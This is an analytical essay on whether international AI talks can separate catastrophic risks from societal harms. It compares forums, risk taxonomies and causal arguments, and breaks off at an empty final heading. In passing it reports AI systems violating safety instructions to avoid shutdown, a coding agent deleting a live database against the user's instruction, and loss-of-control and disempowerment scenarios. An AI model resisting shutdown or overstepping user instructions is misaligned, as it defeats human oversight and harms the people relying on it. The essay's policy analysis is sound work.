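# Can catastrophic AI risks be separated from societal harms in international AI talks?

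## The two groups of concerns and what separating them would mean

International talks on artificial intelligence (AI) deal with two broad groups of concerns. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI contributes to harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the collapse of vital services, though sources differ on how large the harm must be. Societal harm comes from the spread and use of AI in society, and the usual examples are job loss, discrimination, disinformation, surveillance and concentrated power. Every forum has to set its scope, meaning the issues it agrees to address. A narrow agenda covers only catastrophic risks, or a short list of them, while a wide agenda also covers societal harms, benefits or access to the technology.

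The two most common dangers in the catastrophic group are misuse and loss of control. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals or a power grid. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes a defensive exercise in which a model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. Attackers could use the same skill to find flaws. Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. In laboratory settings, AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Both examples show what AI systems can do, but the claim that such abilities will lead to mass harm is a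 forecast.

AI is already causing societal harm. People have used it to turn pictures of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South into sexualised deepfakes. The evidence on jobs is less clear. In one study that the United Nations panel cites, employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel's explanation is that the same technology can produce different results under different institutions.

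### Why governments discuss AI together

National laws can't control much of this, because malware and cloned voices work as well abroad as at home, and a government's ban does little about a server in another country. The most important companies are also few and geographically concentrated. In 2025, by the panel's figures, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. The United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China held 15%. Most governments can therefore neither build nor inspect the systems their citizens are adopting. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the UN's talks on AI in 2026, said that this concentration "leaves other countries with a lot of questions", as Kawamori reported in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic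 harm’*.

National AI rules also conflict. The United Nations panel found that some countries had passed AI laws with "fundamentally contradictory rules" and that jurisdictions had no comparable standards for evaluating AI systems. The US and the European Union took different approaches in the summer of 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a US executive order under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to certain advanced models before release, with no licence required. (Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day; many official texts say "frontier AI".) The EU kept its binding AI Act but delayed the obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. A company that sells in both markets has to deal with both approaches, and a third country has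 to choose between them or write its own rules. When the panel's report came out, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026), warning that the further AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have.

Governments have not lacked places to talk. The main ones differ a good deal in who attends and in how much they try to cover:

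- The AI summits bring together leaders, ministers, companies and researchers. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023; Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and the next will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).
- The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 member states. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, under four themes that the United Nations (2026) lists as opportunities, AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights.
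- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supplies the Dialogue with evidence. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and make no policy recommendations.
- The US-China dialogue dates from September 2026, when, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the two governments agreed to hold it. The White House says "super intelligence" (SI) where Beijing says AI; the term is a diplomatic label and implies no particular level of ability.
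- The G7, a club of seven rich democracies, discussed child safety, supply chains and the sharing of incident reports at its Évian summit in June 2026. The larger G20, which also includes China, India and Brazil, endorsed a set of non-binding AI principles in 2019.
- A network of government institutes that test AI systems began work in San Francisco in November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) had ten founding members, among them Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission. In December 2025 the members took the word "safety" out of the name, and it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

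China is also setting up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Tanner and colleagues, 29 countries, none of them Western, have signed the agreement to establish it.

Even so, attendance is uneven. The panel's report repeats a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. That figure predates the first Global Dialogue, to which 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. A two-day meeting in Geneva does not give a country much influence over a technology, but it does allow more countries to object to an agenda.

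### Four meanings of "separate"

Singapore was early to raise the problem in an official publication. In December 2023, its government brought 42 delegates from universities, companies and governments to the Singapore Conference on AI for the Global Good (SCAI), where they drew up twelve questions about AI. *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023), published by Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information, lists the questions. One is how to mitigate "the catastrophic risks and ongoing harms arising from AI", with a note that opinions differ on their severity, probability, time sensitivity and recoverability. The delegates' questions do not necessarily represent the organisers' views, according to SCAI (2023).

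Those four properties explain much of the quarrel. Someone who looks first at severity and recoverability will worry about an engineered pandemic, because nobody can undo it. Someone who looks first at probability and time sensitivity will worry about this year's harassment and job losses. Neither has made a factual mistake. The delegates' longer commentary, SCAI's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, says it will be hard even to agree on what counts as a "catastrophe". Its proposed warning signs of catastrophic harm include job loss, lawsuits and fake content, as well as computing power and demonstrations of dangerous abilities. These experts therefore saw some of what a diplomat might call societal harm as a possible early sign of catastrophe.

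The Singapore text covers both groups of concerns in one question and does not say what separating them would require. "Separate" can mean at least four things here, and two delegations can argue at length without noticing that they mean different things by it.

Separating the two groups by definition requires a rule that lets anyone tell which group a given harm belongs to, perhaps a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Published classifications of AI risk do not share such a rule.

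If the two groups of dangers had independent causes, a government could reduce one without affecting the other. Open-weight models are a reason to doubt this, because one decision to release a model can contribute to both. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone can download the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The United Nations panel notes that offenders can retrain such models on child sexual abuse material. It also warns of a security gap as open models reach abilities that could threaten national infrastructure.

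Whoever convenes a meeting can mostly decide whether to put catastrophic risks on the agenda without societal harms, or the reverse. Shared causes do not rule this out. For example, burning coal produces both smog and climate change, and governments negotiate the two under separate treaties.

The convener has less power over whether agreement on one group of concerns can survive a dispute over the other. Governments sometimes make agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another, a practice called issue linkage, and a delegation can walk out over something that was never on the agenda. Washington and Beijing are betting that they can avoid this. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of guarding against shared risks while the two countries compete for supremacy in AI. Later that month, according to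 AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he announced one point of agreement, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

AI-made disinformation is one example of how widely the answers can differ. The problem is real. Between July 2023 and July 2024, researchers identified 82 deepfakes impersonating public figures in 38 countries, 30 of which held or planned elections around that time. In one case, callers used a cloned voice of a sitting head of state to urge voters to skip a primary.

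Disinformation is hard to place in either group. Most people would call it a societal harm, and the UN panel discusses it at length under human rights and democracy. But when the panel explains how AI might lead to catastrophic outcomes, it lists disinformation among the malicious uses, alongside cybersecurity and biotechnology. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel, called the present situation an "information Armageddon" in her interview with Kawamori. Even someone who finds that phrase overblown may struggle to say at what point the decay of public knowledge stops being an ordinary societal harm.

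The two groups of concerns share some causes but not all. Platforms that reward engagement spread lies quickly, and did so before today's AI systems existed. Treaties on biological weapons would not address that problem. But AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, can contribute to both groups of concerns. The United Nations panel expects them to make continuous, autonomous influence operations possible, and it regards their growing independence as a reason to fear loss of control.

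Putting disinformation on a separate agenda, by contrast, is easy. The Singapore delegates did this in 2023 by giving disinformation its own question, separate from the one on catastrophic risks and ongoing harms. When the US and China announced their dialogue, both governments promised only to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and did not single out disinformation, according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

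We can only guess whether an agreement would survive a dispute over disinformation. Suppose two governments set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and one of them then traces many fake election videos to the other. Although the channel has nothing to do with elections, it depends on each side believing the other's messages, and suspending it would be a convenient way to protest. Whether it survived would depend on how much both governments valued it, which negotiators can't settle beforehand through definitions or an agenda.

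### The case for each agenda

Supporters of a narrow agenda argue that the largest risks are urgent and that only a few governments need to agree on them. *Managing AI Risks* (2023) calls for preparation "well before they materialize" and points out that the world took decades to confront climate change. Since the United States and China hold nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI clusters, a deal between very few parties could cover most of the relevant development. Rivals who will never agree on free speech or labour law may still want to prevent an attack or accident that would hurt them both. A short agenda also keeps the talks concrete. In *Breaking Down AI Safety*, Hung (2025) warned that the growing scope of the summits could dilute attention and lead to "shallow engagement", although Hung wanted focused dialogues on many themes, including fairness and privacy, alongside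 the broad meetings.

One argument for a wide agenda is that AI is already harming people. Tan (2023) recorded an early form of it in *Visualising Societal Harms of Artificial Intelligence*, where critics of warnings about human extinction called them hype and did not want policymakers distracted from systems already in use. A later version holds that the smaller harms add up. At a session summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, one speaker argued that manipulation, anxiety about jobs and damage to social cohesion compound one another and threaten democracy. A wide agenda could also bring more governments to the talks. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries obtain the skills, computing power, data and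 institutions they need to use and govern AI. A government with no advanced AI industry and no means of testing foreign models has little to gain from talks about those models alone, and its absence matters if misuse can start from any country with an internet connection.

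## Where the line between catastrophic and societal harm is drawn

Both cases assume that negotiators can tell which harms belong in which group. They might decide by the number of people harmed, how fast the harm arrives, whether it is reversible, whether it crosses borders, or whether it depends on the most capable models. Researchers and officials have used all five criteria, which lead to the same classification for a few harms and different ones for many more.

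### How many people

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives one of the few numerical thresholds. It defines a risk as catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population over a wide area but humanity could still recover. It places individual and local harms below that level, such as biased hiring software, privacy leaks and a failure that cuts off a region's electricity. It places existential risks, from which humanity could never recover its full potential, above it.

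A tenth of the world's population is about 830 million people. An attack that blacked out the United States and the European Union would affect about 790 million, which is below that threshold, as would an attack on any single national grid outside India and China. Yet Grey and Segerie's own examples of catastrophe include a cyberattack that cripples one nation's financial system or infrastructure. They also write that catastrophic risks affect "millions to billions" of people, and the bottom of that range is hundreds of times smaller than a tenth of humanity. The one-tenth figure is better read as a rough indication of scale than as a strict cutoff.

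It also leaves a gap. In the same paper, local harms reach thousands to hundreds of thousands of people, so a harm to 5 million or 50 million fits no obvious category. Sexualised deepfakes, with an estimated 1.2 million child victims, fall into this gap.

The word "affects" is also unclear. One of the paper's historical examples is the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people, roughly 3% to 6% of the population of the time. That is below the threshold, so being affected must include surviving. But if any effect counts, a trivial fault could qualify. A small error in all the leading AI systems would come close to the threshold, since at least 700 million people were using them every week by February 2026, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A chart that Grey and Segerie reproduce from the philosopher Nick Bostrom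 avoids the problem by rating severity separately from scope, on a scale from "imperceptible" to "crushing".

A count of deaths sets a much lower bar. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as one example of catastrophe and severe disruption to the global social and political order as another. A pandemic that killed 5 million people would qualify, though it would kill fewer than one person in a thousand. The disruption example has no numerical threshold and covers a wide range of harms, and Chin's six catastrophic risks include environmental damage and geopolitical conflict.

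Neither definition excludes what most diplomats would call societal harm. A threshold based on the number of people harmed distinguishes harms by size, not by whether they involve weapons or jobs. Grey and Segerie's possible catastrophes include mass unemployment, the surveillance of hundreds of millions of people and the failure of democratic institutions because of widespread disinformation.

### Speed, reversibility and borders

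Speed seems a more natural dividing line, since a pandemic spreads in weeks while a labour market changes over years. The Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of the lost jobs in industries highly exposed to AI. Even after four years, the bank could not isolate AI's part in the fall. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report from the Specialized Committee on AI of the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, cites the study to illustrate a harm that accumulates.

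But many small harms happen quickly. In July 2025, an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause all changes. Some of the largest harms may also develop slowly. Chin lists both gradual and sudden loss of control, so a strict test of speed would class the sudden form as catastrophic and the gradual form as societal.

People also disagree about how to use reversibility to classify risks. Grey and Segerie use it to separate catastrophic risks, which allow recovery, from existential risks, which do not. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh treat the two as one class, defined partly by how hard the harm is to reverse. A regional war from which the world recovered in thirty years would be catastrophic under the first definition but might not qualify under the second. Whether a harm is reversible also depends on who has to recover, since a family can't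 recover from the death of one of its members even though society almost always can.

Issues usually reach international agendas because they cross borders, but an AI tool can cross a border while its harm stays local. For example, a police force may buy biased software from a foreign supplier, but the people it wrongly arrests all live in one place. An ordinary malfunction, on the other hand, can spread widely. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, found in 2025 that the generative AI supply chain depends on a small number of chip, cloud and model suppliers. If banks rely on these suppliers for core activities, one outage could hit many banks at once, even without an attack.

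### Harms that need the most capable models

The *International AI Safety Report* comes closest to drawing the line by capability. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations advising. It covers what Bengio and colleagues call "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, a focus they trace to the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park. There are three categories:

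- Malicious use covers scams and other criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as topics that the 2025 edition covered but the 2026 edition leaves to other assessments, including that of the United Nations panel.

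This narrower scope still covers more than catastrophes, since it includes job losses and scams. It excludes privacy, even though a breach can expose far more people than a scam can reach. The criterion is based on what is new about advanced AI, so it helps scientists decide what to study but is little help in judging how bad a harm would be.

This line also goes out of date quickly. Abilities that only the most expensive models have this year will appear in cheaper ones later, and a recipe for a pathogen would be just as deadly if it came from a small model. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that the boundary shifts with the technology, and they define advanced AI without a fixed threshold for size or computing power.

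In the European Union, the same criterion has legal consequences. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, pose "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice describes how to fulfil these duties. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the code's safety chapter, which took nine months, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Under the final text, companies must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

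In the third draft, of March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to an optional one, together with threats to the environment, financial stability and democratic processes. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reconstructs their reasoning: the Act links systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of powerful models, and human rights harms do not mainly stem from those capabilities. This reasoning has some merit. A crude scoring program can discriminate as badly as an advanced model, so rules written for a handful of powerful models are an odd place to address discrimination.

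The critics' best reply came in a joint letter from civil society groups, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025). The groups warned that outside assessors would look only at the risks a provider had chosen to identify, and that providers could refuse to tell European companies building on their models about any others. Making some risks optional was supposed to set priorities, but it would therefore also limit which risks others could find out about.

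CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) added that the draft made Europe an outlier, because the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* had recognised privacy and environmental risks as systemic. That argument is weaker now because the report's 2026 edition dropped both.

The final code partly reversed this change. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, explains that signatories must list possible systemic risks from broad types that include risks to fundamental rights and to the well-being of society. The four specified risks still take priority. A provider must test whether its model could help someone make nerve agents, however serious it thinks the danger is, but it must fully assess discrimination only if it identifies it as a systemic risk of its model. The four compulsory risks are also not purely catastrophic, because they include harmful manipulation,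 which would fit on most lists of societal harms.

Two delegations could agree to put "systemic" risks first and still have nearly opposite agendas, because the term's meaning varies between documents. In the EU code, it covers biological weapons and loss of control. In the *International AI Safety Report*, it covers risks to jobs and autonomy, while weapons and loss of control belong to the other two categories.

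### China's framework and the word anquan

China's main classification of AI risks does not separate catastrophic risks from societal harms. In September 2025, two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator, released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in the framework, from unwelcome political content and falling demand for labour to weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI.

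TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework sorts AI risks by origin. Inherent risks come from defects in models, algorithms and data, and application risks come from how people use them. Version 2.0 added derivative risks, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes as the broader effects on society. China Daily gives disruption to employment as an example.

The current version, the National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), keeps these classes, which do not follow the divide between catastrophic and societal harm. Discrimination is an inherent risk, listed between algorithms that nobody can explain and algorithms that fail under stress. Automated cyberattacks are an application risk. The derivative class includes both damage to social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, and the risk of AI escaping human control,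 which the EU code groups with nerve agents.

Version 2.0 grades the severity of a risk on a separate scale, based on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A regulator could rank a mediocre hiring tool with a hundred million users above a stronger model in a laboratory. This is arguably tidier than the European solution, because the type of harm does not determine its severity in advance.

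The framework is guidance, not law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, compared it to a ruler that regulators can measure companies against in an interview with the state broadcaster (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). A place on the list also doesn't reveal much about priority. Sheehan and Singer point out that China's binding AI rules so far have mainly been driven by control over political content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs playing smaller roles.

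Language partly explains this breadth. The "safety" in the framework's English title translates *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. English speakers tend to use "safety" for accidents and malfunctions and "security" for attacks and hostile states. When version 1.0 appeared, China Daily (2024) called it a framework on AI "security". The Chinese title of a set of industry commitments from July 2025 uses *anquan* once, and the official English title, reprinted by the journalist 汪 (2025) in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, translates it as "Security and Safety".

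In policy texts, *anquan* covers more than either "safety" or "security" does in English. One sentence in version 3.0 calls for timely action against risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. The same document lists export controls as a supply chain risk, describing "certain countries" that use technological monopolies to cut others off from chips and software. An American official who proposes talks limited to AI safety probably has weapons and loss of control in mind, but a Chinese counterpart could raise US chip controls in those talks because *anquan* covers them too.

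### Sorting by the response a harm needs

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2026 report instead makes catastrophic and existential risks one of five classes. The other four are misuse and crime, information integrity, failures of critical systems, and slow effects on society and thinking. They concede that the classes overlap. For example, help with dangerous knowledge counts as misuse and the spread of dangerous capabilities counts as catastrophic, so a chatbot that explains how to culture a pathogen belongs in both classes.

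The report bases its priorities on how urgent a situation is and how grave its consequences could be. Fast but local harms, such as a wave of voice-cloning fraud, need a quick response, while slow and widespread harms need long-term monitoring. If a harm could be fast, widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test for it before release and keep the means to shut the system down. Other harms need only routine management. The same type of harm can fall into several of these categories, and the report sets no numerical threshold for any of them.

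Numbers would have been hard to apply in any case. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), an earlier report from the same programme, records a rise in AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The 2026 report gives about 2,700 for 2024. Both use data from the same monitor, run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. According to the 2026 report, the monitor relies on media coverage, and changes in its collection methods can alter the totals.

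The two reports also show how much a document's scope depends on its purpose. The 2025 report, issued by the World Internet Conference's AI Safety and Governance Program and posted as a preprint a year later, proposes a framework centred on the United Nations that treats safety, equal access to AI and the division of responsibilities as parts of a single system. The 2026 report concentrates on risk and leaves out military uses, though it calls them important. Severity cannot justify that omission, because military uses pose some of the gravest dangers.

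Campaigners for red lines, meaning things that no AI system or user should ever be allowed to do, cite a wide range of harms to support specific demands. Maria Ressa, now co-chair of the United Nations panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. Its text warns of engineered pandemics in the same sentence as disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations. The organisers' examples of possible red lines also include both AI control of nuclear weapons and self-replicating systems, and mass surveillance and machines that pose as people.

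The call warns of mass unemployment but does not include it among its examples. The omission makes sense because a government can forbid a system to copy itself, while preventing mass unemployment is a goal of economic policy rather than a rule that a developer could break. When Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh summarise the initiatives on red lines, including this one, they mention only self-replication, deception, power-seeking, cyberattacks and help with weapons, and leave out the societal harms.

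### Eight harms, five criteria

The table below applies the five criteria to a severe but plausible case of each harm. A "yes" counts towards calling the harm catastrophic. The entries are judgements, and readers may well dispute some of them.

| Harm | Affects a tenth of humanity? | Strikes within weeks? | Hard to reverse? | Harm crosses borders? | Needs advanced AI? | Side of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
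| AI-assisted pathogen | Yes, if it spreads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a novice | Catastrophic |
| Attack on a power grid | Only in India or China | Yes | Usually not | Sometimes | Not always | Moves |
| Loss of control | Possibly | If sudden | Yes | Probably | Yes | Catastrophic, except perhaps on speed |
| Mass job loss | Possibly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Moves |
| Election manipulation | Only in India | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Moves |
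| Biased policing | No | No | Partly | No | No | Societal |
| Concentrated power | Possibly | No | Often | Yes | Partly | Moves |
| Chatbot harming a child | No | Sometimes | Yes, if the child dies | No | No | Societal, except perhaps on reversibility |

The pathogen is the clearest case of catastrophic harm. There is even some evidence that this harm depends on advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A trained virologist might not need such help, so the danger extends beyond novices who use AI.

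A grid attack doesn't clearly meet the five criteria for a catastrophe. Engineers can usually restore the power, though any deaths among patients in the meantime are irreversible, and hackers shut down parts of Ukraine's grid in 2015 without today's AI. Most people still consider a grid attack a grave danger because a long blackout would disrupt hospitals and water supplies, which none of the criteria measures directly.

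Election manipulation moves between the two categories for a different reason. Before Ireland's presidential election in 2025, a deepfake video falsely announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The platform took it down after people reported it. The harm was fast, national and fairly reversible, and it did not require an advanced model. A similar deepfake in India, which has nearly a billion eligible voters, would pass Grey and Segerie's threshold based solely on the number of people affected. A court can order a new vote, but it can't easily restore voters' trust in the videos they see.

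Mass job loss and concentrated power fail the test of speed but might pass most of the others. Whether job loss can be reversed depends heavily on what governments do about retraining and income. Concentrated power is harder to undo because those who hold it can resist. It is also the harm on which official texts differ most. It is not one of the EU's four compulsory risks, and it does not appear in the chapter headings of the *International AI Safety Report*. In China's framework, it appears as technological monopoly by other countries.

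The number of criteria a harm must meet matters as much as the criteria themselves. If negotiators required all five, a narrow agenda would include only the pathogen and a sudden loss of control, and few governments would accept leaving out the grid attack. If negotiators required only one, everything in the table except biased policing would qualify, and a person who had spent years in prison after a false match could fairly dispute that exclusion.

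## How societal harms and catastrophic risks affect each other

Even if negotiators agreed on which harms are societal and which are catastrophic, one kind could still help cause the other. The causal argument against separation is that disinformation, job loss and surveillance weaken the institutions that hold a society together, which makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to contain. Talks limited to catastrophic risks would therefore leave out some of their causes. Each step is plausible, but the conclusion depends on how strong the links are, and researchers have proposed quite different causal chains.

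### Small harms that add up

In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his worries about AI differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites the interview as an example of a division between existential risks and societal harms, which she rejects. She describes the usual picture of existential risk as decisive, meaning that a superintelligent system destroys humanity or its prospects in one abrupt event. Under what she calls accumulative risk, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

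Her thought experiment takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made reasoned public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has worn away trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

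The last step in the chain, from a terrible crisis to a permanent one, is the least convincing. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example. But the pandemic is better evidence that a shock can spread quickly than that the world can't recover from it. She also mentions a weaker version, accumulative catastrophic risk, which is easier to defend because it doesn't require an irreversible collapse.

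The trigger in her story is an attack on power grids, which almost any narrow agenda would cover. An agreement that prevented the attack would have prevented this particular collapse. The accumulative argument is stronger if a society that fragile would soon have collapsed after some other shock, since no treaty can prevent every shock.

Accumulating harm is also hard to cover in a treaty. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that such harm can develop through repeated use and feedback between systems, without any single event that clearly breaks a rule.

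### AI that makes other dangers worse

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make the more modest claim that existing AI, and AI clearly on its way, could be a risk factor, a concept they take from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely or reduces people's ability to respond to one, even if it isn't a catastrophe itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which could push them to develop or use weapons of mass destruction.

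One of their chains leads from social media to pandemics. Recommendation systems that maximise engagement promote emotional and misleading posts, including false claims about vaccines. People who believe the claims, or who no longer trust the authorities, are less likely to follow health advice, so the next dangerous virus spreads further. Another chain begins with rivalry over AI between states. It could lead developers to take less care over safety and, if the rivalry turned military, raise the chance of a nuclear first strike. A third begins with surveillance, which could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely. Under Ord's definition, that would itself be an existential catastrophe.

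These chains do not include estimates of how large each effect is. Opposition to vaccines, for example, is much older than recommendation systems, so AI can account for only part of it, and the paper does not calculate how much. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge this and call comparisons drawn from their diagram of causes "speculative at best". They tentatively single out tension between states as especially important for future research, because it affects five of the six sources of existential risk in the diagram. This gives little support to opponents of narrow talks, since a narrow agreement between the United States and China might be one of the better ways to reduce that tension.

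### Losing influence without a crisis

A third account, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), argues that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in more and more roles, until they can't get that influence back. This could happen without an attack or a rogue system.

They argue that these systems serve people tolerably well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thinking, which gives companies and governments a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to paying for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. If AI did most of the work, companies would need fewer workers, and people would have less money to spend as customers.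 Both kinds of influence would shrink. Companies could then use their profits to lobby against rules that might slow the change, so a loss of economic power would lead to a loss of political power.

Oil states offer a partial precedent. A government funded mainly by oil revenue depends less on its taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to behave similarly, especially if automated police and soldiers never refuse an order. The obvious remedy, state support for everyone whose job had disappeared, could backfire by making people economically dependent on the state just as the state became less dependent on them.

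It is doubtful that people would let this happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes matters worse and describes societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a similar point about companies run by AI, arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Jedlička's criticism is a little hard on Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not organise to stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, but they do not estimate how often this would defeat a determined electorate. Jedlička does not find resistance especially reassuring either, because fear of advanced AI could provoke serious social conflict before the technology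 arrives.

It is also unclear how anyone would recognise the danger in time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests watching for an early stage in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, even though the teams' output reflects human values less well. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points among their open research questions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the concept still needs a formal framework to define it clearly, even for military systems alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a demanding standard, under which people must have lost their influence and permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. The job losses economists have measured so far are far from meeting that standard.

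If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments have a strong reason to discuss societal harms internationally. A country that limited AI to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind one that did not, so they think their remedies depend on international coordination. But the resulting agreement would deal with taxes, ownership and human oversight, and their argument does not require the same delegates to settle rules on pathogens.

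### Institutions as a source of failure

Virginia Dignum and Jeanna Matthews co-hosted a session on moving beyond technical safety at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026. Both chair the technology policy council of ACM, an international society for computing professionals. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026), Dignum argued that AI does harm because it is "embedded in institutional, economic and political systems", not only because of flaws in models, data or training. She still called further work on technical tests crucial. Matthews asked whether anyone could take AI safety seriously if harmful uses had no consequences for those responsible.

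Suppose a welfare office uses an accurate program to detect fraud but gives claimants no way to appeal. The few people it wrongly accuses will lose their benefits. A better model would wrongly accuse fewer people, but they still couldn't appeal. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly argues that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human goals and values, can't by itself prevent harms that arise from the interactions between AI systems, people and institutions.

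An office in which nobody is responsible for the software will probably be slow to correct unfair decisions and repair security flaws, and better management would help with both. This argument connects societal harms and catastrophic risks more directly than a story about 2040 does.

At the same session, ACM's president, Yannis Ioannidis, instead distinguished the safety of AI from the safety of its use. He saw no social issue in the technology itself and wanted regulation to apply to its input data and its uses. That would make separation easier, with engineers responsible for the technology and governments for its use. However, loss of control does not fit this division well, because a model that evades a shutdown during testing is dangerous before anyone puts it to use.

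### Harm from incidents and from the response

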